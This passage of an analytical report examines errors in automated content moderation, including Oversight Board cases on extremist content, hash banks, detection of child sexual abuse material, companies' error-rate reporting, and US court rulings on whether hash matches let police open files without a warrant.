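The Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Meta's moderation decisions, publishes enough detail to trace some errors to their source. *Mention of the Taliban in news reporting* (2022) describes a case in which a news outlet's Facebook page reported a Taliban announcement about schooling for women and girls. A user clicked "report post" but never completed the complaint. The click still triggered a classifier, which flagged the post and sent it for human review. The Board found that an Urdu-speaking reviewer then wrongly judged the post a violation.

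According to the Oversight Board, the outlet appealed the next day, and a second Urdu-speaking reviewer made the same mistake. Meta then placed the post in a queue for reversing wrongful removals, but nobody reviewed it there. The Board blamed how the software ranked the queue and asked whether Meta had assigned too few people to Urdu. Both reviewers had the context and still made the wrong decision. Their instructions may have contributed, since the Board asked Meta to narrow its definition of "praise" and to make clear that news reports may include positive statements about a designated group.

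The problem with moderating the Arabic word "shaheed" was Meta's rule itself. People often translate the word as "martyr", but they also use it for victims of accidents, wars and terrorist attacks, and as a name. Meta presumed that anyone who applied it to a designated person was praising them, so it removed all such posts, even those that reported on the person or condemned them. Meta told the Board that the word probably accounted for more removals than any other word or phrase on its platforms.

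The Oversight Board's *Referring to Designated Dangerous Individuals as "Shaheed"* (2024) gives examples of posts Meta would remove under the ban, including a complaint about the state of a road named after a designated person and a human rights defender's account of a summary execution by the state. A reviewer who followed the rule perfectly would have removed both. The precision figures Meta now publishes wouldn't reveal such errors, because the people who label the samples judge whether a post violates the rules, and these posts did.

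After the attacks of 7 October 2023, the Board commissioned a study of more than 12,000 public posts containing the word and found only two that supported Hamas. This evidence is limited because the researchers could see only posts that were still online after Meta had removed those it considered violating. However, Meta told the Board that it had seen no change in how people used the word.

A minority of the Board wanted to keep the ban or adopt a more cautious alternative. Some argued that terrorist groups use "shaheed" to glorify killers, which may help them recruit. Others thought there was too little data on the harm and on the number of wrongful removals to justify relaxing the rule. CyberWell's *Shaheed* (2024) warned that the change might promote pro-terror content and urged Meta to put more resources into enforcing its other rules.

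Meta accepted the Oversight Board's main recommendations and now allows the word unless the post also contains praise or a signal of violence, such as a picture of a weapon. Afterwards, the daily number of posts that contained the word and had more than 50,000 views rose by 19.5%, according to Meta's *Expanding Free Expression Across Cultural and Civic Discourse* (2025). Some of the increase may be due to news events rather than the rule change, and the number of posts doesn't show whether the additional ones were harmless.

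The same tension between reporting and promotion arose in Syria. In November 2024 a self-described journalist posted a speech by a commander of Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS), a designated group whose offensive was about to overthrow the government. The commander told the government's soldiers to flee, defect or die. Meta took the video down in less than 15 minutes, after almost 5,000 views, according to the Oversight Board. The speech contained threats, but it also gave nearby civilians information about an approaching army. In *Add Tools to Stop Policies Causing Information Imbalances During Conflict*, the Board asks Meta to restore the video under a newsworthiness allowance, an exception for posts of public interest. Here too, the policy was mainly at fault. By contrast, *Link to Wikipedia Article on Hayat Tahrir al-Sham* (2025) reports that Meta conceded an ordinary enforcement error after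 removing a Bulgarian comment for linking to a Wikipedia article about HTS.

### Lower thresholds in a crisis

After 7 October, Meta faced a surge of violent posts and lowered its classifiers' removal thresholds for material from Israel and Gaza. In the second week of November, an Instagram user posted a video of dead and injured people, including children, after a strike on or near Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza. The caption condemned the attack and tagged human rights and news organisations. Meta's software removed the video as graphic violence.

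The user appealed, and software rejected the appeal because the classifier was highly confident that the video broke the rules. Nobody looked at the video until the Oversight Board chose the case. Meta had removed it for showing visible internal organs, but then conceded that it couldn't tell whether any were visible. It also conceded that, either way, a video shared to raise awareness should have stayed up behind a warning screen.

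The Oversight Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital* decision (2023) points to several failures. The classifier misjudged the video, Meta's lower threshold made such mistakes more likely, and the automatic rejection of the user's appeal removed the chance to correct this one. The written rule also gave reviewers no warning-screen option for videos of internal organs outside a medical setting, so even a careful reviewer following it might have removed the video. As of 11 December, Meta had not restored its earlier thresholds.

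### An exact match can still be the wrong answer

A week after the attacks, a Facebook user posted a video of a woman begging her kidnappers for her life as they drove her away on a motorbike. The caption urged people to watch it to understand what had happened. Meta had already put the video in a hash bank, and its software matched and removed the post. The match was correct, and the removal followed Meta's rule, which banned any footage showing identifiable victims at the moment of a designated attack, even if the person who posted it condemned the attack.

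The reason for sharing the footage had changed. Families wanted the world to see the hostages, and the Israeli government and news organisations circulated the footage, partly to answer people who denied the attacks. The Oversight Board's *Hostages Kidnapped From Israel* (2023) accepts Meta's original ban but faults the company for taking too long to relax it. The ban was reasonable in the first days, but the hash bank kept applying it after it had become a bad rule.

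The same problem affects the hash bank that companies share through the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT). Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube agreed to create it in December 2016, and by July 2020 it held over 300,000 unique hashes. A member company can add the hash of an item it judges to be terrorist content under its own policies. The companies based the shared bank's definition of terrorist content on organisations on the UN Security Council's sanctions list. As of 2020, they sorted entries into categories that included imminent threats, graphic violence against defenceless people, glorification of terrorist acts, and recruitment or instruction. Another category covered the 2019 Christchurch mosque attack and other incidents handled under GIFCT's emergency protocols.

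So the first judgement belongs to a member company, and outsiders can't easily check it. York's Verfassungsblog article notes that nobody outside GIFCT oversees the bank and that it is unclear how many entries were identified by people and how many by software. Each company decides what to do about a match. Human Rights Watch expects small companies to remove the item because they lack the staff to review it. If they do, one wrong entry can affect many services.

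Even when an entry in a hash database is correct, a match shows only that the new file contains the listed material. That largely settles the matter for CSAM, which is abusive whoever posts it. But a television station's copy of a terrorist group's film contains the same footage as the original, so it would match too. Perceptual hashing can make this worse, since it may also match a news report built around the footage.

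The categories could help if companies handled each one differently. Instructions for an attack have few innocent uses, so it makes sense to remove them automatically, but a film of an atrocity often has news value, so a person should review it. A bank can also store decisions to keep content up. After the Al-Shifa case, Meta added the hospital video to a bank so that identical copies would stay up behind a warning screen. That would protect other people who shared it in grief, but also anyone who posted it to celebrate the deaths.

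### Languages with fewer examples and fewer reviewers

Language gaps lead platforms to miss harmful posts and to remove legitimate ones. Macdonald and colleagues mention hate speech that platforms failed to remove in Ethiopia and Romania, and activists in Egypt, Syria and Tunisia who reported wrongful removals. In Myanmar, where the military used Facebook to incite violence against the Rohingya in 2017, an expert told Human Rights Watch that Facebook probably had too few Burmese-speaking moderators. Its software also couldn't process Zawgyi, a font widely used for Burmese, so people had to find most of the posts.

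In *Beyond Dataset Creation*, Riabi, Mouilleron and colleagues (2024) collected 2,650 texts in English, 2,650 in French and 2,499 in Arabic, covering jihadist and far-right material. They trained a classifier to rate how strongly each text called for action, on a five-level scale. It scored 64.6 out of 100 in English, 65.7 in French and 59.4 in Arabic on macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each level and weights all five levels equally. A version that shared most of the model across languages but had a separate final layer for each scored 68.8 in French and 59.5 in Arabic.

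The classifier may have struggled with the genre of the Arabic texts rather than with the language itself. *Cloaked Classifiers* (2024) describes a related dataset in which the English texts came from forums and platforms such as Telegram, the French texts came mostly from social media comments, and the Arabic texts were mainly religious texts about jihad. The scoring also counts rating a text "high" instead of "very high" as a mistake, so a score of 65 doesn't mean that a platform would wrongly remove 35% of posts.

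The choice of human labels affected the classifier's score more than the language did. Its French score of 65.7 came from a test against labels by the contractor who had also labelled its training data. The score fell to between 50 and 53 when Riabi and colleagues used labels that combined several annotators' judgements. Agreement among annotators was poor, especially in English. For calls to action, it was 0.13 in English and 0.43 in French, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

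Tests of language models on extremist material don't always measure the mistakes that matter most for news and archives. *Extreme Speech Classification in the Era of LLMs* (2025) compares how well Llama and GPT-4o models sort 4,933 Indian examples of extreme speech into derogatory, exclusionary and dangerous. The test contains no news reports, so a model could score perfectly and still mistake a news report for dangerous speech. *IYKYK* (2025) tests whether seven language models can recognise, find and define the private vocabulary of extremist communities. When a model has to find such terms in a post, the test scores only how it handles one chosen word, so wrongly flagging other words doesn't lower its score.

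Platforms could report the figures these tests leave out. The Oversight Board has repeatedly asked Meta for error rates by language, and in the "shaheed" opinion it asked for classifier results that outsiders could compare across languages or regions. Meta told the Board that it tests accuracy across a whole policy area. Results at that level, like Meta's pooled precision figure, could hide poor performance on a single Arabic word.

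### When minutes matter

Leaving videos up until a person has checked them can also harm people. In March 2019, a gunman livestreamed his attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in which he killed 51 people. Hundreds of visually distinct versions of the video soon circulated, and each copy that stayed up exposed the dead and their families to further humiliation. In October 2023, people feared that the hostages' captors would broadcast executions. The Oversight Board accepted that banning all hostage videos was reasonable in that first week, because such footage can be used to threaten a government and degrade the captives.

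The HTS speech drew almost 5,000 views in under 15 minutes. At that rate, a livestreamed murder left up for an hour before review would draw around 20,000 views. A service has only one hour to comply with a removal order from an EU authority.

The usual compromise is to remove first and review afterwards. Whether that is sensible depends heavily on how long the review takes. Suppose that an hour of propaganda online does ten times as much harm as an hour of wrongful removal. If review takes equally long whether the video is left up or removed, removing first is better whenever the chance that the video is propaganda exceeds 9%. If a reviewer could check the video within an hour while it is still up, but a wrongful removal lasts 40 days, removing first is better only when that chance exceeds 99%. News loses its value quickly, so it may be fairer to count only the first two days of a wrongful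 removal, but the threshold is still 83%.

For a livestreamed killing, an hour online might do 1,000 times as much harm as an hour of wrongful removal. Removing first is then better if the probability of a violation is above 49%, even if a wrongful removal takes 40 days to reverse. If only the first two days of a wrongful removal count as harm, the threshold falls to 5%. The case for immediate removal is therefore strong during an attack and much weaker for footage of its aftermath, or for a speech that journalists are covering.

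A delay of 40 days is realistic. Meta began to allow hostage videos on about 20 October, but at first only from accounts in a programme that guarantees extra human review, because it wasn't sure it had enough reviewers for everyone else. It extended the exception to all accounts on 16 November, 40 days after the attack, and only for new posts. Meta reduced the damage by withholding strikes, the penalties that can lead to a suspended account, when it removed a video because of a match in its banks. Withholding strikes is an easy and sensible part of any remove-first policy, but it doesn't help the people who needed to see the video.

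The later review also has to happen whether or not the user appeals. In the first quarter of 2020, Facebook removed 6.3 million items as terrorist propaganda, and users appealed only 180,100 of the removals, or about 3%. According to Human Rights Watch, Facebook restored 22,900 items after appeals and 199,200 without one, so it restored almost nine times as many through its own checks. In the Al-Shifa case, the user appealed, but the software that had made the mistake also did the second check.

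Even a prompt review may not keep war-crimes evidence online, because the video may break the rules. Platforms can take such a video out of public view and keep a copy. Facebook says it will preserve removed content for 90 days after a valid request, but international investigations often begin years after the crime, and investigators can't request a video they don't know exists. Human Rights Watch proposes an independent archive, drawing on the US system in which companies send child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which may keep it indefinitely.

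## What do classifiers get wrong about child sexual exploitation?

A copy of a known abuse image breaks the rules whoever posts it, so the poster's purpose matters less here than it does with extremist footage. But a new photograph doesn't show how old the person in it is or why someone took it, and a chat log may not show whether two people are cousins or strangers. Platforms run separate tools for known images, new images and text. The text tools mainly look for grooming, in which an adult wins a child's trust in order to abuse the child. The three kinds of tool fail in such different ways that a single error rate for "CSAM detection" means very little.

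Many of the published rates come from the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025). It covers a temporary exception to EU privacy law that allowed messaging and email services to scan for child sexual abuse. Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and the social app Yubo submitted figures for 2023 and 2024.

### Known images

Chance matches between unrelated pictures seem to be extremely rare in hash matching. The European Commission puts PhotoDNA's false positive rate at one in 50 billion at most. The estimate comes from 2019 testimony to the US Congress by Hany Farid, who helped develop the tool. Microsoft processed 9.6 billion items worldwide in 2024, so at that rate it could expect about one chance match every five years.

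Google's reviewers nevertheless rejected 18 of the 1,576 items that its hash matching flagged in 2023, and 10 of 1,834 in 2024. These figures are compatible with Farid's, because his is a false positive rate and Google's are shares of flagged items. But if Google's matching is about as precise as PhotoDNA, it would have to check 1.4 trillion images to produce 28 chance matches. More likely, most of the 28 correctly matched entries that shouldn't have been in the hash bank, or were pictures on which two reviewers disagreed. In that case, labelling the first copy more carefully would reduce the errors, but better matching software would hardly help.

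### New images

Google introduced a classifier for new images in 2018. Its engineers trained it on illegal images the company had found in users' accounts, and on harmless ones so that it wouldn't flag babies in the bath or children running through a sprinkler. That training should help with the most common family pictures, but three things remain hard to judge from the file alone.

One thing classifiers get wrong is age. The law depends on how old the person was, while a picture shows only how old they looked, and people of the same age can look very different. A toddler is plainly a child, but nobody can reliably tell a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old by appearance. German crime statistics also separate children under 14 from adolescents aged 14 to 17, so the same uncertainty can change which offence the police record.

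The context of a picture is even harder to judge. A parent may photograph a naked child on a beach, or a rash for a doctor, and an abuser may take a picture that looks much the same. In The New York Times' *A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor* (2022), law professor Kate Klonick says it is difficult to account for "things that are invisible in a photo", such as the intentions of the person who took it. Sometimes the child took the picture. According to the German interior ministry's press release *Sexueller Missbrauch von Kindern* (2025), minors make up almost half of the suspects in cases involving sexual images of adolescents. Many young offenders filmed themselves, or forwarded pictures to people their own age without thinking about the law. A classifier may correctly flag such a picture as illegal, but the picture doesn't show whether there is an adult abuser to find.

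Classifiers can also misjudge whether an image is synthetic. Reports to NCMEC that involved generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024, according to the European Commission. Offenders can generate a picture from a written prompt, alter an existing abuse image, or turn an innocent photograph of a child into a sexual one. An altered holiday photo shows a real child in a scene that never happened, so whether a picture is real may have no simple answer. The origin may make little difference to whether a platform removes the picture, but it matters a great deal to the police, who could spend weeks looking for a child who doesn't exist instead of a real one who needs help.

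The best-known accuracy figure for new images comes from Thorn, a US non-profit that makes detection software, which states that its users can set its classifier to 99% precision. The Commission equates this with a false positive rate of 0.1%, but the two are different measures, and both can be true only if at least 9% of the items tested are CSAM. The share in live traffic is far lower. Microsoft identified CSAM in about 2.7 of every million items it processed. At that base rate, a new-image classifier with a false positive rate of 0.1% that missed nothing would make about 1,000 false flags for every 2.7 correct ones, a precision of about 0.3%. To reach 99% precision, it could wrongly flag only one innocent item in 37 million.

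Microsoft's figure includes only what the company found, so the true base rate is higher. A platform can also run a classifier on a smaller, riskier set of uploads. Still, a buyer needs to know what the test set contained. The buyer also needs the recall at the 99% setting, which the Commission's report doesn't give.

### A photograph for the doctor

On a Friday in February 2021, a father in San Francisco noticed that his toddler's genitals were swollen and took photographs to track the problem. A nurse asked the family to send pictures before a video appointment the next morning. The doctor used them to diagnose an infection and prescribed antibiotics, which cleared it up. The New York Times identifies the father only as Mark.

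Mark's phone automatically backed up the photographs to Google, where the classifier for new images flagged them. The reporter saw the pictures and thought the flag was understandable because they were explicit photographs of a small child. Under Google's procedure, a human moderator would then have checked whether they met the US federal definition of CSAM. Google disabled Mark's account two days after he took the photographs, and it also reported him to the CyberTipline.

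Google had consulted paediatricians so that its reviewers would recognise medical conditions in photographs. Claire Lilley, the company's head of child safety operations, later said that the reviewers had not detected a rash or redness in Mark's pictures. But Mark had noticed a swelling, and a reviewer who doesn't know the child may not be able to tell that anything is swollen. The nurse's request and the doctor's diagnosis would have settled the question, but neither was in the photographs. The reviewer looked at the same images as the classifier and made the same mistake. Correlated errors like these make a second check much less useful than it seems.

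Google then searched the account further and found a video from six months earlier of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman, which it also considered problematic. Mark could no longer watch the video, but he thought he had probably filmed his wife and son on a pleasant morning. According to the digital rights group EFF, which strongly criticised the company, Google employees went through his entire collection of family and friend photos. Seeing more pictures evidently didn't help them, because they could doubt his reason for taking any of them and couldn't settle that doubt from the picture itself.

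The San Francisco police obtained a warrant for everything in the account, including searches, messages and location history. The investigator, Nicholas Hillard, concluded that "no crime occurred". He tried to tell Mark, but Mark's email address and phone number were both with Google and no longer worked. Mark learned of the investigation from a letter that arrived in December.

By then Google had rejected his first appeal, in which he had explained the infection. He appealed again with the police report, but Google rejected that appeal too and later told him it would permanently delete the account. A spokeswoman said the company stood by its decision. Missing context can explain the first review but not the rejected appeals, because Google had his explanation both times and, the second time, the findings of an investigator with access to the whole account.

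The same thing happened to a father in Houston a day later. His child's paediatrician had asked for the photographs. A detective cleared him after reading their messages, but he didn't get his account back either. In 2021, NCMEC alerted the authorities to "over 4,260 potential new child victims". Both boys were in that count, so the errors also inflated a figure that people cite as evidence of the system's success.

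Two cases are too few to show how often this happens. Google disabled more than 270,000 accounts for child abuse material in 2021. Jon Callas of EFF guessed that there might be "tens, hundreds, thousands more" innocent users among them, since few people would publicise such an accusation.

### Conversations

Software for detecting grooming rates a conversation on a series of characteristics, combines the ratings into a probability of grooming, and sends the conversation to a person if the probability is above a threshold. Grooming looks like friendship for much of its course. An aunt who asks her niece to keep a birthday present secret may use similar words to a stranger who asks a girl to keep their chats secret, and the difference lies in each adult's relationship to the child. A single message also means less than the way a conversation develops over weeks. So the software is prone to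 flag affectionate relatives and teenagers flirting with each other, and to miss an adult who hasn't yet written anything unusual.

Yubo reported to the European Commission that its grooming detection was 87% accurate on average. This figure is its precision, the share of flagged conversations that moderators confirmed, so it doesn't measure how much grooming the system missed.

The Commission also cites a meta-analysis in which machine-learning methods reached 92% accuracy, meaning that they classified 92% of all conversations correctly. In use, they would probably do far worse than Yubo's software, even though the figure sounds better. If one conversation in 1,000 is grooming, and the software correctly classifies 92% of the grooming and 92% of everything else, only about 1% of its flags would be correct.

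The number of grooming reports NCMEC received that concerned the EU rose from about 7,700 in 2022 to about 106,000 in 2024. Better detection, wider reporting and more grooming could each have contributed, but it isn't possible to tell from the totals how much each did.

### Five companies, four ways of counting

The companies' error rates for the EU look comparable until one checks how each company worked them out.

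| Company | 2023 | 2024 | What the rate measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1.14% | 0.54% | Items flagged by hash matching that reviewers rejected, as a share of those flagged |
| Meta | 0.32% | 0.12% | Items restored, as a share of all items Meta acted on |
| Yubo | 20% | 13% | Flagged cases on which moderators took no action |
| LinkedIn | 0% | 0% | Reversed account restrictions, as a share of appeals |
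| Microsoft | None | None | Too little data, according to the company |

LinkedIn identified three items in two years and calculated its rate by dividing zero by zero, which is undefined. Yubo's rate is the highest, but it covers only the detection of new CSAM and grooming, so comparing it with Google's rate for hash matching would be unfair. The European Commission describes Yubo's figure as covering grooming in one place and both grooming and new images in another.

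Meta's apparently very low rate, like TikTok's reinstatement rate, depends on users appealing and winning. In 2023, users appealed against about 254,500 of Meta's 3.6 million removals and other actions, and Meta restored about 11,600 items. These were 0.32% of all the items Meta acted on and 4.6% of those users contested. If the uncontested decisions had been wrong just as often, the error rate would have been 4.6%, about fourteen times the rate Meta reported. The true figure may well be lower, because people who knowingly share abuse images have less reason to appeal. It could also be higher if Meta rejected good appeals. The Commission describes all these rates as reflecting only the accuracy of the technology, which can't be right for a rate that also depends on how many users appeal.

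All five companies reported that people check material found by hash matching, though the Commission's report doesn't give the share that a person saw. Google reported for 2023 that people reviewed every possible new image before it went to NCMEC. Google, Microsoft and LinkedIn also check the quality of entries in hash databases, and Google and Yubo test their reviewers' decisions. Meta alerts a reviewer to large clusters of matches, which could help it catch a bad entry.

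The data have serious gaps. No company separated its errors by technology, and the companies didn't use the standard reporting form, which they argued had arrived too late. Google, Meta and Yubo didn't say how much they scanned, so their false positive rates can't be calculated. None of the tables includes a count of the abuse that went undetected.

Governments' data were little better. EU member states recorded about 709,000 reports in 2024, while NCMEC counted about 951,000 for the same countries. Portugal provided no count for any year, and most countries couldn't link convictions to the reports. The Commission concluded that the data were insufficient to determine whether the scanning was proportionate, but that there were "no indications" that it was not. That isn't very reassuring when the data are so incomplete.

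### The Instagram bans

During 2025, many users complained that Meta had wrongly banned them from Instagram and Facebook, often for alleged child sexual exploitation. More than 500 people contacted the BBC, according to the BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police*, and over 36,000 signed a petition. Some had been banned for other reasons, including a man with cancer who lost access to his support groups for 12 days over alleged breaches of cybersecurity rules. Some of the people who complained may also have broken the rules, so these figures don't show how many bans were wrong.

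Confirmed errors are fewer, but some are serious. In May, Meta banned a former teacher from London whom the BBC calls Ryan. He spent a month appealing, and the BBC understands that a human moderator checked the case in June and upheld the ban. At the end of July, Instagram restored his account and wrote, "We're sorry we've got this wrong." Hours after the BBC asked about him, Meta banned him from Instagram again and from Facebook for the first time. Two days later he got his Facebook account back, but not his Instagram account.

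Lucia, a 21-year-old in Texas, lost her account for just over two weeks. She suspects the cause was a picture of herself and a friend of the same age in bikini tops, because she thinks they look younger. That would be an error about apparent age, but Meta never told her which post was at fault. Meta restored her account without explanation about seven hours after the BBC raised the case. Restoring an account isn't an admission of error, as the apology to Ryan was, but it is hard to see why Meta would return one to somebody it still believed had exploited children.

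Meta acknowledged in June that it had banned some Facebook Groups by mistake, but denied a wider problem on Facebook or Instagram. It declined to comment on individual cases, though it often reversed the bans when the BBC asked about them. Users also accused Meta of letting AI decide appeals, and the company didn't respond to that accusation. Ryan's case suggests that a person was involved at least once and made the same mistake.

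These complaints and reversals don't give an error rate. Meta announced in July that it had removed 635,000 accounts over sexualised comments and imagery relating to children, but nobody knows how many of the people who complained had accounts among them. The reversals do show that Meta's appeals process left some mistakes uncorrected until a journalist contacted the company. This also makes the error rates Meta gave the European Commission less reliable, since they count only the mistakes it corrected.

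### Half of Germany's reports

Germany's federal police, the Bundeskriminalamt (BKA), received 205,728 reports from NCMEC in 2024. Of these, 106,353 were relevant under German criminal law and 99,375 (48%) were not, according to figures published jointly by the Bundesministerium des Innern and the BKA. In 2023, 89,336 reports were relevant and about 50% were not. Members of parliament quote the 89,336 figure in the Bundesregierung's *Sexualdelikte gegen Kinder* (2025), the German government's answer to their questions.

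The BKA assesses whether a report describes a crime in Germany, while the company that sent it was applying its own rules and US law. The software can correctly flag a picture that breaks a platform's rules but isn't criminal in Germany, so the BKA's assessments don't show that the software is wrong half the time. Sweden also told the European Commission that correctly reported material may not be criminal under Swedish law. NCMEC has a legal duty to forward the reports, as the German government explains, so someone has to apply German law after they arrive.

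The reports also differ in origin, since some begin with a hash match, some with a classifier, and some concern conversations. At some companies a person has already confirmed the material, and there a rejection by the BKA means that two people disagreed. The 48% also leaves out false flags that a platform's reviewers caught before reporting. The classifiers' error rate could therefore be lower or higher than that. Estimating it would require the BKA to publish why it rejected each report and how the platform found the material, but the press release gives only the totals.

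The number of relevant reports is also not the number of offenders, since several reports may concern one person. BKA president Holger Münch said the agency ultimately passed on about 16,000 cases to state authorities, according to heise online's *Sexual abuse*. Sometimes the software is right about the file but the user has done nothing sinister. The Bundesregierung cites someone whose phone automatically downloaded a picture from a group chat, and parents who found such material on their child's phone and forwarded it to warn the school. Since a 2024 change in the law, German prosecutors have been able to drop such cases.

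The 48% does measure extra work for the BKA, whose staff had to assess about 270 reports a day that were not criminally relevant under German law. They could have spent that time on the other reports. How report quality affects investigations is a matter for the police and courts.

### What a miss costs

A missed copy of a known image prolongs the humiliation of a victim whom the police may have found years ago. A missed new image can be worse, because it may be the only sign that someone is abusing a child now. Fallon McNulty, who manages the CyberTipline, told The New York Times that her analysts generally escalate material they haven't seen before, since it may show a child who "isn't out of harm's way". A timely flag on grooming could prevent the abuse. NCMEC received 21.3 million reports in 2025 and escalated more than 53,000 (about one in 400, or 145 a day) that were urgent or involved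 a child in imminent danger.

In *Keine Entwarnung*, published by the German police agency BKA, Münch argues that the rules in force since early April 2026 have left a gap in the detection and reporting of both abuse images and grooming in the EU. He welcomes efforts to close the gap with an interim arrangement until April 2028, but warns that without a permanent law the police would lose the chance to stop offenders.

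These are strong reasons to set a low threshold for new images and have people sort out the results, an approach the European Commission also describes. Whether it works depends on how accurate the reviewers are. With the classifier that makes 1,000 false flags for every 2.7 correct ones, spending a minute on each flag takes about six hours per real image, which is worthwhile if it might end a child's abuse. But if the reviewer, like the one in the earlier example, wrongly confirms 2% of the innocent pictures, the company will report 20 innocent images for every 2.7 real ones. Strangers will also have looked at about 1,000 innocent private images to find those 2.7.

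To report fewer innocent images than images of abuse, the reviewer would have to wrongly confirm less than about 0.3% of the innocent images she sees. That would be hard, because the images that reach her are the ones most easily mistaken for abuse. She might manage it with bath photographs but fail with medical ones, because judging those requires knowing who asked for them.

A company can reduce the damage without raising the threshold. It could ask for a second opinion when a picture might have a medical purpose, and keep a suspended user's data until the police finish investigating. Klonick wants companies to have a "robust process" for clearing and reinstating people. Reporting Mark quickly may have been defensible, since a new image might show a child in danger. Google could still have restored his account once the police found no crime.

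## What changes for police and courts when no person has looked at the file?

A Google reviewer had looked at Mark's photographs before the company reported him, even if she misjudged them. In many other cases, no one reviews the file before a detective opens it. In the US, this can determine whether the detective needs a warrant, and occasionally whether a conviction is upheld.

### From the platform to the police

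When a company in the US learns of apparent child sexual exploitation on its service, it sends a report to NCMEC's CyberTipline, typically with the file and the user's email and IP addresses. NCMEC adds what it can, such as a rough location, and passes the report to police in the right area, which in the US often means a regional Internet Crimes Against Children task force. An officer opens the file and, if it shows abuse, asks a judge for a warrant to search the user's account and then the user's home.

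On the report form, a company states whether it viewed the "entire contents" of the file. In *United States v. Maher*, described by Judge Raggi (2024), Google answered "No". Its software had matched an image in Ryan Maher's email account in January 2020 with one that a Google employee or contractor had previously judged to be CSAM. NCMEC didn't open the file either, and seven weeks later it sent the file to the New York State Police, marked "unconfirmed". An investigator opened it without a warrant and described it to a judge, who issued a warrant to search Maher's accounts. With a second warrant, the police searched his home and found about 4,000 images and five videos.

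NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts 21.3 million reports for the year. Just over 300 companies sent all but about 170,000 of them, and five of those companies accounted for more than 75% of the total.

NCMEC calls a report a "referral" if the company has given police enough to work with, usually user details, the imagery and a possible location. It calls a report "informational" if the company has given too little, or if the image has gone viral and many people have already reported it. In 2025 NCMEC counted more than 18.8 million referrals and more than 4.5 million informational reports. Together these exceed the 21.3 million reports received, so the two counts must overlap in some way, and neither gives a reliable share of the total.

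In more than 10% of the companies' reports, or at least 2.1 million, NCMEC couldn't work out where the offence had happened. Federal agencies can still see these reports, but NCMEC can't refer them to local police.

More than 1.1 million reports came from Amazon AI Services, which had detected possible CSAM in datasets for training AI. Even if Amazon's software was right about every file, the reports contained nothing about an offender or a victim that police could act on. They also inflate the statistics on generative AI. NCMEC counted 1.5 million reports connected with the technology in 2025, up from 67,000 the year before, but without Amazon's the figure would be about 400,000. NCMEC says Amazon's reporting improved significantly in early 2026.

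### What police may open without a warrant

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution generally requires police to get a warrant before searching something a person can reasonably expect to keep private. It restricts the government, not private companies, so Google can scan its users' files without a warrant. The legal difficulty arises when Google passes a file to the police.

Under the private search doctrine, police may repeat a private party's search without a warrant, but they may not go further than the private party did. The leading case is *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), in which law-enforcement officers re-examined a package that FedEx employees had opened. The Supreme Court allowed this without a warrant because the owners had no privacy left in what the employees had already seen, and it was virtually certain that the package held nothing else of significance.

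If a Google reviewer opens a user's file and reports it, a detective can therefore open it too. In other cases, the reviewer opened only a different copy, perhaps years earlier and in someone else's account, and software matched the user's file to that copy. Federal appeals courts, called circuits, each set the law for their own region, and six have ruled on exact matches.

| Circuit | Case | Does an exact match let police open the file without a warrant? |
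|---|---|---|
| Fifth | *Reddick* (2018) | Yes |
| Sixth | *Miller* (2020) | Yes |
| Ninth | *Wilson* (2021) | No |
| Second | *Maher* (2024) | No |
| Fourth | *Lowers* (March 2026) | No |
| Eleventh | *Brillhart* (July 2026) | Yes |

Bloomberg Law's *US Law Week March 2026 Circuit Split Review* (2026) describes the circuit split after the Fourth Circuit ruled against police in Virginia. The Eleventh Circuit's ruling in July made the split even.

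### The case for treating a match as enough

The Eleventh Circuit, which a law blog quotes at length in *CA11*, starts its reasoning with the person at Google who looked at the first copy and judged it to be CSAM. An exact hash match then establishes that the new file is the same as the old one. The software did no more than "save one flesh-and-blood individual the trouble" of confirming what another had already concluded. The police were virtually certain to find CSAM in the file, so opening it told them nothing significant.

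The Fifth and Sixth Circuits also relied on the "near-perfect accuracy" of hash matching. In *Miller*, the Sixth Circuit put the chance of two files sharing a hash by coincidence at about one in 9.2 quintillion.

That number concerns only whether the files are the same, not whether the reviewer judged the first one correctly. Courts often know little about that judgement. Raggi points out that Google's manager didn't explain what a reviewer had to find before labelling an image, or who had labelled the one that matched Maher's. NCMEC has its analysts review a file at least three times before it adds the hash to the list it shares with companies, which ought to reduce reviewers' mistakes.

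When Google's reviewers checked its hash matches in the EU, they confirmed about 99.2% of them. A judge would very probably grant a warrant based on that rate. It is less clear that the rate amounts to "virtual certainty", particularly if the same software sends hundreds of thousands of reports a year.

### The case for requiring a warrant

Courts on the other side start from what the police learned by looking. In *Maher*, Google's software had established only that two hashes matched. Google apparently keeps only the hashes, so it couldn't tell the police how old the child was, how many children there were or what was happening to them. The investigator learned all of that when she opened the file, so her search went further than Google's.

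Judge Berzon (2021), in *United States v. Wilson*, makes the same argument about four email attachments. Google had sent the police a code for each image indicating the child's stage of development and whether the image showed a sex act. The agent left the codes out of his warrant application and instead described what he had seen in the images. Since his application depended on what he saw, it is hard to argue that looking told him nothing new.

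The argument is weaker if one compares the agent with Google's reviewer instead of with Google's report, because the agent saw the same picture the reviewer had seen, assuming the match was exact. The Second, Fourth and Ninth Circuits reply that Fourth Amendment rights are personal. Maher couldn't have objected if the police had searched the original file, because it belonged to someone else. By the same logic, another person's inspection of that file couldn't remove Maher's privacy in his own file.

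Comparing the file to a book may make the disagreement easier to see. Anyone who has read one copy knows what the others contain, and the Eleventh Circuit thinks that settles the matter. The Second Circuit would answer that the police still need permission to open your bag and look at your copy.

Police can still use hash matches under a warrant requirement. Raggi thinks Google's match may well have given the police probable cause, the level of suspicion they need for a warrant. The police could probably have obtained a warrant if they had applied for one.

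A ruling against the police usually doesn't free the defendant. Maher's conviction stood under the good-faith exception because the investigator had reasonably believed that she didn't need a warrant. The Ninth Circuit did vacate Luke Wilson's conviction, because the trial court had found that good faith wouldn't make the evidence admissible if the search was illegal, and the government didn't contest this. A California appeals court had approved the same search of the four images a year earlier.

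Good faith will probably help the police less over time. An officer in New York can no longer easily claim that she thought the law allowed her to open an unviewed file without a warrant. The San Diego task force that investigated Wilson already gets a warrant whenever the company hasn't viewed the images.

### Matches that aren't exact

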